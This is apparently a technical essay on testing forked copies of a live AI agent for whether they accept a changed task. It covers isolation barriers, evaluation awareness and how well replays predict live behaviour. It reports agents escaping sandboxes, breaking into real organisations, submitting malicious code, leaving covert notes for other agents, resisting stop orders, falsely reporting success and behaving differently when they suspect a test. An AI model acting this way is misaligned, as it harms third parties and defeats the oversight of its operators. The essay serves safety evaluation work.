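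A fork that obeys its new instructions can still do harm through a service it shares with the live agent. If the live agent has put its deletions in the company's central job queue, a fork told to stop will cancel them, passing the test but disrupting the live migration. The fork therefore needs its own queue, just as it needs its own long-term notes.

The server that runs the language model may also be shared, along with its saved calculations. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests on seven families of open models. In 25 of 63 audited cases, calculations left over from an abandoned run changed a later protected decision, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text. The tests don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, but deleting a fork's files may not remove every trace of it.

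Unfinished requests are harder to spot, because the database may still be working on a call that timed out even when the agent is between tool calls. Suppose the live agent sends the new database a request to insert batch 41, the call times out, and the operator then takes the snapshot. The fork looks for the batch, doesn't find it, and sends the request again. If the fork can reach the live database, 500 customers may end up with two records each.

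Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents handle failures like this in 25,930 runs with simulated services. The runs involved failed calls but no forks. The strongest models were told to do everything exactly once. They duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs when it had already taken effect and they could check, but in 56% of runs when the request was still under way. Li proves that checking can't solve this unless the agent knows how long a request can take, because until the request takes effect, the service looks the same as if the request had failed.

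The better remedy is a key, a reference that the service is meant to act on only once. When every service accepted keys, the duplicate rate in Li's study fell from 28% to 4%. But keys only prevent repeats, and a fork that changes its task sends new requests, which the service will carry out. The fork's own report can't be relied on to reveal the problem either, since agents reported success in 90% of runs where they had duplicated something.

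Messages to people can't be undone. A fork might email the database team, "I have stopped the migration at record 20,000, as requested." The team could start searching for missing customers while the live agent is still moving batch 41. Sixty forks could send sixty such emails, and a reply could reach the live agent and tell it about an order it never received.

### Personal data in the copies

A fork can violate customers' privacy even if none of its actions reach the outside world. The two databases together hold 40,000 customer records. Sixty forks, each with a branch of both databases, create sixty more places where someone could read all of those records, even if the branches share storage. The results of each fork's commands also contain customer records, which pass to whoever hosts the language model, and perhaps to a second model that scores the run, and then stay in the test logs.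 If a customer asks the company on Thursday to delete her data, deleting it from the live databases doesn't remove it from Tuesday's snapshots.

Engineers usually replace real names and addresses with invented ones, but this is awkward in a fork because the agent's context already contains real records from earlier batches. If they disguise only the databases, the agent will find different names for the customers it moved an hour ago. Disguising the context as well would change the input whose effect they want to test. They also have to preserve the duplicates, misspellings and odd addresses that help make the job realistic.

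An agent in a sandbox can also learn more than the sandbox's builders expect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed an agent in a sandbox on its research platform and took some steps to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. An operator should therefore limit how many forks carry real records and who can read their transcripts, and set a date for deleting the forks and transcripts.

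### How each barrier changes the test

The operator can block these routes in several ways, but most of them take away something that the live agent has.

| Barrier | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Contact with anything outside the sandbox | Someone makes an exception, for instance for the language model | Every command that needs an outside service fails |
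| Separate test accounts | Use of the live agent's logins | The test account also opens something shared | The account may lack the old one's history or permissions |
| Duplicated services | Changes to the originals | The copy contains its own scheduled tasks | Small if the copy is good, but copies can be expensive |
| Read-only access | Writing to live data | Reading exposes personal data, and may take a job off a queue | Deletions fail, so the agent can't continue its old task |
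| Simulated tools | Any real action, if every command goes to the simulator | The simulator itself may have access to live services | Later results may contradict earlier ones |

Read-only access is poorly suited to testing whether an agent accepts a changed task, because an agent whose deletions fail may accept the new task only because it can't continue the old one. A tool simulator at least lets the agent believe that a deletion worked.

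For the migration, the best compromise is probably to duplicate both databases and put the copies on a closed network. The fork can reach only those copies, the language model and a dummy mail server. It gets a new login that has the old permissions, but only on the copies. The engineers should also switch off any scheduled tasks in the copied databases, since a task that emails customers about changes to their records would also email them from the copy.

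The dummy mail server accepts each email and returns the usual confirmation without delivering it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which holding an agent's outside actions for checking reduced irreversible mistakes. However, nobody receives the emails to answer them. An agent that emails its manager to ask whether the order is real will wait for a reply, so a tester may have to write one.

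Zheng and colleagues propose a more selective filter, which they haven't yet built. It would log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log, return the recorded result for a repeat, and block a different request until someone declared a new branch. This could prevent double payments, but new requests matter most in a task-change test. The filter is designed to allow deliberate exploration, so declaring a fork as a new branch wouldn't by itself stop it from contacting a real bank.

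Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that isolation can ruin a test. Real attackers use the internet, so a test of whether a model could help one is less realistic without it. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. The migration agent is easier to test realistically in isolation because it needs only two databases and an email system. This would be much harder for an agent that books travel on hundreds of websites.

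### When testers wrongly assumed isolation

Isolation can fail even at organisations that routinely test dangerous models. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on several of its models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared an internal service, which undermined the isolation. One team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was, and the tests resumed.

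Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got online. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, grouped into three incidents, in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests, left the connection open. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later made a wider search and now counts four incidents.

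In one of Irregular's tests, the target company's invented name matched a real internet domain that Irregular's checks had missed. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. That figure deserves caution because Irregular didn't give the total number of incidents, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts thought Irregular's account left key questions open. Irregular also traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario.

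AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm. Its staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but by then it had been going on for up to three days. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing built to watch the test as it ran.

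### What the incidents imply for forks

None of these cases tested a task change on a fork. The agents' job was to break into something, often with misuse filters switched off, whereas the migration agent's job is to move records. Some of their tasks may also have been impossible, while an order to stop is easy to obey. In the OpenAI test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through their unauthorised channel.

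These numbers don't give a rate for forked tests either. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of AISI's runs, while the six runs in Anthropic's first search make up about 0.004% of the total. The testing conditions explain at least part of this nearly two-thousandfold gap. In these cases, people believed something false about the test environment, or misjudged what an agent would do in it, and found out late. The same can happen with a forked test.

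A fork of a working agent is riskier than these tests in one respect. Anthropic observes that a test environment can appear low-risk when everything in it is fictional, but the migration fork contains real customer records and perhaps a working password. The incidents also suggest that a leak can be worse when the agent wrongly believes it is in a test. Several of Anthropic's models treated real systems as part of the exercise, and one noticed evidence against this but reasoned its way back to the same belief. A forked agent that believes its databases are fake may be careless with them, and if the operator has made a mistake, they could be the live ones.

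Agents at both OpenAI and AISI left messages that other agents found and used. If sixty forks can write to the same folder, one could leave a note that affects the others. That would be a leak between tests even if nothing reached the internet, and the results would no longer be independent.

### Checks before calling a fork harmless

Several of these organisations have listed what they would now do differently. OpenAI (2026), in a post on tests by outside partners, says it will review how testers agree on the scope of a test, isolation, the handling of logins, monitoring and the conditions for stopping. For the migration fork, the operator could turn such lists into these checks:

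- Before the agent starts, a program inside the fork tries to reach the live databases, the email system and the internet with every login the fork holds. Every attempt should fail.
- The program adds a harmless marker record to the copied databases. The operator confirms that it doesn't appear in the live databases or in any other fork.
- The operator looks for queued jobs, unfinished requests and unspent approvals in the snapshot, and confirms that none can take effect outside the fork.
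- If the test uses invented names or web addresses, someone checks them against real ones before every run, because a stranger may have registered one since the last.
- A monitor that the agent can't alter watches outgoing connections during the test and can stop all the forks at once.

The first of these is the most important, because a written promise of isolation only records what someone believes. A commentary in SC Media recommends keeping a dated record of each run with the harness version, the network rules actually in force, the permitted targets and the safeguards. If the operator later finds a fault in the set-up, they can use the record to identify the affected tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter method that decides exactly whether a fork is safe and backs its decisions with machine-checked proofs. But the method needs a complete record of what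 the agent has done and a model of the rules that apply, which many operators won't have.

Instructions to the agent are also a poor barrier, though they can help. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if they had been clearly told which systems were off limits. The operator should add any such limits to the live agent's standing instructions before taking the snapshot, so that the fork and the live agent have the same instructions.

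A fork that passes every check could still do harm. The checks test only whether a simple program can get out by routes its writers thought of, and OpenAI's agents found routes that their testers hadn't considered. For a stronger agent, or one with more reason to resist, the operator should run the forks on separate machines and put nothing on them that the company can't do without.

### The risk compared with a live test

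A fork that leaks can be worse than the live test it replaces, because there may be sixty of them. Let r be the chance that the agent resists, n the number of forks, and f the chance that isolation has failed for the whole batch. One live test puts r resisting agents on the live databases on average. The forks put

f × n × r

there, if each leaked fork behaves as the live agent would. The forks are therefore safer by this measure only when f is less than 1/n. With sixty forks, the chance of a failure in the shared set-up has to be below about 1.7%, whatever the chance that the agent resists.

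An operator can meet that standard more easily with two barriers than with one. If the closed network and the separate login each have a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. The failures may not be independent, since an engineer who mistakenly copies the live settings into the fork could restore both the live address and the live password. It also makes sense to run one fork alone first and check the live databases' logs before starting the other fifty-nine.

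The calculation leaves out the large advantage that an isolated fork doesn't interrupt the live migration, even when the agent obeys. Live tests have advantages too. A person is usually watching the one agent, whereas a batch of forks may run overnight unattended, and a live test makes no extra copies of customer records.

An operator who can't complete the checks can fall back on replaying the transcript with every command blocked. The replay still shows customer records to the model, but the model can't delete any.

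## Can the agent tell that it is being tested, and does that change its answer?

The barriers that isolate a fork from the live system also leave signs that the agent can notice. On the migration fork, the mail server accepts every message but nobody replies. No new customers register, the clock may show last Tuesday, and an engineer may have named the copied database "customers-branch-07". An agent could infer from these details that it is on a copy, much as the agent in UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* worked out who was running its sandbox.

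The agent might also guess from the order itself that it is being tested. If it has spent a day moving records and is told to abandon the job with one batch left, it may suspect a test even when every file and service around it is genuine. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) call suspicion that comes from the surroundings environment-driven, and suspicion that comes from the request task-driven. Forking removes many of the clues in the environment because the fork inherits real files, tool results and history, but it can't remove clues in the order, which the operator adds.

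### Clues in the environment

It is hard to measure how recognisable a test is. Researchers can search an agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but an agent may notice a test without mentioning it. They can have a model rate how test-like a transcript looks, as Biyani and colleagues did, but such ratings can be high even for real work. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) instead gave a judge model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and had it pick out the test. They repeated this with many real transcripts. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so a rate of 50% means the judge does no better than chance.

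The researchers applied the measure to Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In a Petri audit, one model (the auditor) plays the user and makes up the results of the commands that the model under test issues. They used five scenarios in which the model under test had to fix a bug, faced a test it couldn't pass, and was told not to alter the tests. When the auditor invented everything, the average realism win rate was 4.6%. When it could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the rate rose to 32.8%. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the real transcripts were 25 of Kissane's own Claude Code sessions.

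A fork of the migration agent already has all of those real materials, and its commands run against copied databases instead of returning results made up by an auditor. A test on the fork should therefore look more real than these audits did, though Kissane and colleagues didn't test a fork.

Souly and colleagues separately measured how much the environment helps a model recognise a test. They took logs of AISI staff using Claude Code and had a model summarise the task in each one. Then they ran the same tasks again in a simulated environment, built by intercepting Claude Code's requests to Anthropic and copying its tools and its handling of context. Because the tasks matched, a model could tell the reruns from the originals only by using something other than the task. Most of the models they tested did worse than chance when shown one of each. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus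 4.5, picked out the rerun 62% of the time.

That is encouraging for testing on forks, but the models date from 2025, and a stronger model may find clues that these missed. AISI has since expanded its tests and run them on newer models, including a pre-release version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways of making Petri audits more realistic. For coding audits, they put the model under test inside a real harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, so that its instructions, tool definitions and automatic reminders matched those of real use. They also developed critique refinement, which revises each message or tool result before the model under test sees it. The auditor drafts four versions. In each of two rounds, a second copy of the model under test criticises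 every draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. The copy then compares the revised drafts in pairs until one is left. The table gives the realism win rates.

| Model under test | General audits | With critique refinement | Coding audits | With a real harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
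| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In the coding audits, using both methods together worked better than using either alone. Each model judged its own audits, so the low rates for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may partly reflect these models' skill at spotting tests. Self-judging is the right comparison for an operator, because the agent under test is the one that must not notice the test. But most of the rates are far below the near-chance results at AISI. One likely reason is that AISI reran ordinary work, while Ahlqvist and colleagues used scenarios designed to draw out bad behaviour, and a harness cannot make those scenarios ordinary.

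### Clues in the request

Kissane and colleagues found this limit in a scenario closer to a task-change test, in which the model receives alerts that it is about to be shut down and has an opportunity to prevent this. Even when the auditor had real prompts, tools and code, the realism win rate was near 0%. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The researchers used a different set of real transcripts for this scenario, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 32.8% for the bug-fixing scenarios. Within this scenario, though, the request was clearly a stronger sign of a test than the surroundings were.

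The AISI study found the same thing with a different kind of task. Its main scenarios cast the model as a research assistant at an AI company and gave it chances to sabotage safety research. The simulated environment had passed for real on ordinary work, but in these scenarios every model rated its transcripts as more test-like than real ones. Some models also said, without prompting, that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason before answering. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% with reasoning.

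An order to change tasks can be less strange than sabotage or a shutdown alert. Developers often redirect their coding agents, and "leave that, I need the complaints report first" is an ordinary thing to say at work. In the study by Biyani and colleagues, a formal shutdown notice made replayed developer sessions look much more like tests.

Unusual requests can also look like tests to models when they are real. When Kissane and colleagues gave the judge two real transcripts and asked which was the test, it tended to pick conversations in which the user had asked for something harmful. When Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, answered real requests of this kind, about 1% of their replies mentioned that the conversation might be a test.

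Souly and colleagues draw a reassuring conclusion from this kind of suspicion. If the agent gets the same unusual request in real use, it should become suspicious there too, and the test still represents real use. The point can be put as a formula. Let s_F be the share of forks on which the agent suspects a test, s_L the share of identical live orders on which it would suspect one, and Δ the change in its refusal rate that suspicion causes. If Δ is the same in both settings, then

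refusal rate on forks − refusal rate live = Δ × (s_F − s_L)

Suppose suspicion lowers the agent's refusal rate by 8 percentage points, and the agent suspects 60% of forks but would suspect only 30% of live orders. The forks then understate the live refusal rate by 2.4 points. If the order is the only clue, the agent is equally suspicious on forks and live, so the refusal rates match even if it suspects a test every time. An agent that dismisses a genuine stop order as a drill is still a problem, but the forks would reveal it.

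The argument assumes that the operator sends the fork the same order the live agent would get, and that suspicion of the order doesn't lead the agent to investigate its environment. A suspicious agent may check whether its emails get answers or whether new customers are still registering. These checks would reveal the dummy mail server on the fork but nothing fake on the live system. An odd request can make small flaws in the fork matter more, so an operator who expects the order to arouse suspicion has more reason to fix them.

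The company could measure both kinds of clue with its own logs. A judge would first compare unaltered forks with the live agent's work after the same snapshots, to reveal clues in the environment. It would then compare forks that received the order with live sessions in which someone really redirected the agent. The judge has an advantage over the agent because it sees two complete transcripts side by side, while the agent sees only its own, up to the moment it answers. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat the suspicion a model voices as a lower bound on its awareness, and its ability to identify a test when asked as closer to an upper bound.

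### When realism changes the request

Making a test more believable can change what it tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that critique refinement moved audits away from their intended purpose, because the dramatic parts of a scenario are often the least believable. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5. Only about 9% of its criticisms reflected the audit's purpose, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

The refined audits were longer, more gradual and less blunt than the originals. A judge's score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. The refined audits also gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, so the three increases don't by themselves show that models behave worse when a test looks real. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, but had refused in the original audits, where the harm was obvious.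 Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't taken and skipped required approvals, and the longer jobs gave it more chances to do both.

Making a stop order more realistic can remove the conflict that the test is supposed to create. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when it had found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a person. The realistic audits never put it in that position, and its score fell. Similarly, an operator who softens "stop the migration now" into "when you get a moment, could you look at the complaints?" may get a more natural message but lose the conflict. It is safer to decide first what the order demands, including how soon the agent must stop, and then make only changes that preserve that demand.

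Testers can also choose between improving their tests and running more of them. Ahlqvist and colleagues spent about as much computing on long audits with many branches as they had on critique refinement. The most alarming branch of each long audit contained more concerning behaviour than the refined audits did, but it was much less realistic. They think longer audits are the better way to find misbehaviour in current models, which rarely appear to game evaluations, and that realism matters more when someone wants to rely on a result that shows no misbehaviour. For forks, this suggests starting with many low-effort runs to look for refusals, then making the test more realistic if none appear.

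### Does suspicion make models behave better or worse?

An agent can recognise a test without changing its answers. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance. An agent without it might also become less obedient when it suspects a test, for instance because it thinks the records are fake and carrying on will do no harm. The forks would then produce false alarms rather than false reassurance.

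Kissane and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible tests when they made their audits more realistic. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic versions, but the margins of error were wide. This is some evidence that recognition matters little for that kind of cheating, though not strong evidence, because a judge could still identify the more realistic audits about two-thirds of the time. They also suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% sure which situation it is in, and their audits may never have moved the models across such a threshold.

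Press accounts of Siren, a test that Anthropic published in November 2026, suggest that Claude models behave better when they think a situation is real. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with bait outside that would help them finish. According to Wired's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), each weakened sandbox sits inside a second one that is cut off from the outside world. An agent that gets out therefore reaches only the bait, and the researchers can watch what it does next. The same arrangement would suit a fork, where it would let the operator see whether an agent that refuses the new task also tries to escape.

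Six models went through more than 1,700 scenarios. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Anthropic counted a model's action as misuse only when no reasonable reading of the scenario would permit it. By that standard, the four most recent models misused the bait in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 12.7% and Mythos 5 in 25.8%. Anthropic cautions that these rates don't estimate how often models do this in ordinary use.

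The claim about behaving better comes from O'Rahilly, who told Wired that experiments other than Siren suggest Claude acts more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. The published Siren figures don't settle the question. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four recent models voiced suspicion of a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the two older ones in 29% and 36%. The more suspicious models behaved better, which seems to conflict with O'Rahilly's remark, but they had also received more training against crossing such boundaries. The researchers say they can't tell whether the caution comes from suspicion or from training, and Infobae adds that they don't think this training fully explains the improvement in Mythos 5.2.

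Instructions had a clearer effect in Siren, because the researchers changed them deliberately. Clubic reports that describing the sandbox and adding six rules to the instructions cut the rate of leaving the sandbox by 68% to 96%. This is another reason to give the forks exactly the same instructions as the live agent.

Anthropic did more than count remarks about tests when it assessed Mythos 5.2. According to cheema, the company used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. This is evidence that such awareness influences behaviour, but cheema objects that the assessment gives little or no indication of the influence's direction or size, so readers can't tell whether to trust the audit results more or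 less because of it.

When a test misses bad behaviour, the model was not necessarily hiding it. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its cybersecurity incidents revealed. The models may have recognised that they were being audited, or the audits may never have created the circumstances that trigger the behaviour. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution.

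### Varying only the clues

Forks can isolate the effect of suspicion, which comparing different models, or audits with different content, can't do. The method is the same half-and-half comparison that tests a suspected copying fault. The operator adds a clue, such as a configuration file that mentions an evaluation, to a random half of the forks and makes the rest look as much like the live system as possible. Both halves get the same data, permissions and instructions, and the same order in the same words. Whoever scores the runs shouldn't know which half they came from.

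After each run, the operator asks the agent how likely it thought it was that this was a test. Without that check, a result of no difference would be ambiguous, because the agent may have overlooked the clue, or may have already recognised every fork. The effect of suspicion on the refusal rate can then be estimated as

Δ = (f_C − f_N) / (s_C − s_N)

where f is the share of forks that refuse, s is the share that suspect a test, C marks the forks with the added clue, and N the forks without it. Suppose the agent suspects a test on 90% of the forks with the clue and refuses on 2% of them, while on the others it suspects a test 40% of the time and refuses 6% of the time. Then Δ is −4 points divided by 0.5, or −8 points. If suspicion has the same effect on all the runs, an agent that never suspected a test would refuse 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2% of the time. The operator would have good reason to treat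 the 6% as too low.

The estimate is reliable only if the clue affects the answer through suspicion alone, and many obvious clues also affect it in other ways. An agent that sees a database called "disposable-copy" may infer that the records are worthless and be more willing to abandon them, even if it never suspects a test. A note saying that someone will score the run raises suspicion without changing the records' value. Using several kinds of clue would help show which ones matter. The operator should also look at each snapshot separately, since suspicion might make the agent more obedient early in the job and less obedient near the end, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

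The operator would need nearly 400 forks in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6% and 2%. The resister from the earlier calculation resists 20% of orders it believes to be real but recognises 95% of forks, so it would refuse on only 1% of the ordinary forks, and on none of those with the added clue if the clue always reveals the test. Detecting that difference would take roughly 800 forks in each half. A resister might also deny having suspected anything, which would make the estimate of Δ unreliable, but the operator could still compare the two refusal rates.

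## Does the answer on a copy predict the answer on the live system?

Comparing forks with one another can show that a copying fault or a clue changes the agent's answer, but not whether the live agent would answer as the copies did, because every run is a copy. Testing that requires making predictions from copies and checking them against real use. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with chat models, and their study is the most direct evidence on how well a replay predicts live behaviour. However, they never asked a model to change its task.

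### Forecasts from replayed conversations

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. To forecast how often a newer model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers replayed an older model's conversations to it and counted how often each kind appeared in its replies. Once people were using the newer model, a grading model counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in the replies they received, using the same instructions as for the replayed conversations.

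The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the replays more realistic and froze a revised set of forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team later corrected two mistakes in the figures used to check the forecasts, and both corrections made the replays look less impressive. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

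The replays did best at predicting the direction of large changes. For nine kinds of forbidden content, OpenAI also had a conventional test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 of the 27 rates for this content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the conventional test did so in 7. In three of its six failures, the conventional test showed no change because no model produced any extremist content in it.

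A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average error was no lower (p = 0.66). They came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine with smaller changes, where a forecast of no change is hard to beat. The replays' advantage on larger changes is useful, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. The migration agent's operator could similarly forecast that an agent which has accepted every order so far will accept the next one, and forks are worth running only if they can improve on that forecast.

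The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
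| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays' predictions were least accurate for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted that this behavior would become about six times rarer, but it became three times more common.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, nine of the 20 forecasts were off by more than that, and all nine were below the real rate. These errors come from a single release and may share a cause. But if forks had the same bias, the live agent would refuse more often than its forks.

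### Where the largest errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay doesn't work like the real product, or because people talk to the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. If R is the rate of misbehaviour in that replay, then

real rate / forecast = (real rate / R) × (R / forecast)

The real rate and R involve the same model and type of conversation, so the ratio between them measures the effect of the replay environment. R and the forecast involve the same model and environment, and differ only in whether the conversations came from GPT-5.4's users or GPT-5.2's, so comparing them measures the effect of that difference. The two effects can partly cancel, so a small total error doesn't prove that both are small.

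The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Older conversations alone accounted for at most the factor of about 2.5 mentioned earlier. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the replays ran through different software from the real product, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking's dependence on a tool may also be relevant, since tools that rely on changing outside data are among the hardest things to reproduce.

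A fork of the migration agent starts from the live agent's current conversation, so it avoids the problem of relying on older ones. It also reproduces far more of the environment than a chat replay does. But any remaining differences between the fork's environment and the live one are of the kind that caused the largest errors at OpenAI, and the barriers around a fork add more.

OpenAI got a more encouraging result on work closer to the migration. It replayed employees' coding sessions to GPT-5.4, the model that had produced them, with a tool simulator in place of the real tools. OpenAI reports that misbehaviour rates in the replays were "just about, within error bars" of those in the real sessions. This was a check on a model already in use, not a forecast, but it suggests that a careful copy can reproduce how an agent behaves in ordinary coding work.

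The live system's behaviour also changes over time. In ChatGPT, the typical rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. A result from a fork made in March may therefore no longer hold in May.

### Whether the replays looked like tests

The researchers had GPT-5.2 read conversations in a fresh context and classify each as real use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for mentions of being tested and of how people oversee it.

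| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8%, alignment tests only |
| Reasoning considers the oversight process | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

On all three measures, the replays looked about as much like tests as real conversations did. The comparison with conventional tests is less impressive than it looks, because many of those tests are easy to recognize from their exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

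The replays raised slightly less suspicion than real use. One reply to a forum post about the study by Williams and colleagues suggests this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and the replays lacked some of these surprises. If so, the agent could be less suspicious on a fork whose tools never fail than on the live system.

These conversations contained only what users had really written, so the 5.12% shows that an old conversation can pass for real. A task-change test adds an instruction, which could still give the agent a clue that it is being tested.

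### What the forecasts leave out

None of the 20 categories covers whether a model accepts a changed task, so a model could avoid all 20 behaviours and still refuse to stop. Eleven are types of harmful content, including harassment, extremism, help with self-harm and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are types of dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as hiding uncertainty, claiming to be working in the background, and saying a job is done when it isn't. A few of these could come up in a task-change test. An agent that says it has stopped the migration while its deletions continue is misrepresenting its work, and one that asks three times whether the operator is sure is seeking needless confirmation.

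The forecasts covered single chat replies. The researchers found in early experiments that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates, but this may not hold for a task change, where the agent can agree in its first reply and then go back to the old task. The forecasts also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and the interface that other companies use to build products on the models, so they probably would have excluded an agent like the one moving customer records.

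Forks can also predict the overall refusal rate correctly but be wrong about particular cases. Suppose forks and live agents each refuse 5% of orders, but the forks refuse early in the job and the live agents refuse near the end. An operator who used the forks to choose a safe moment to give the order would choose badly. The company needs to know what its agent will do at record 20,000, so it needs evidence that forks and live agents agree case by case.

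### How much sixty acceptances rule out

Suppose for now that forks predict the live agent perfectly. Sixty acceptances in a row still leave room for refusals. If the agent refuses with probability p, the chance of sixty acceptances is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

This is the upper 95% bound. An agent with a higher refusal rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing sixty independent trials without refusing. The two-sided interval mentioned earlier reaches 6% because it splits the same 5% error between its two ends. With no refusals, the operator needs 299 independent trials to lower the bound to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

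The 4.9% bound applies only to forks. If the live agent refused 1.5 times as often, matching OpenAI's median error, the bound would rise to 7.3%. If it refused 21 times as often, as in the calculator case, the bound would exceed 100% and rule out nothing. Those factors come from rare misbehaviour in chats, and there is no particular reason to expect them here. But they show that a modest error in the copy can matter more than running another hundred forks.

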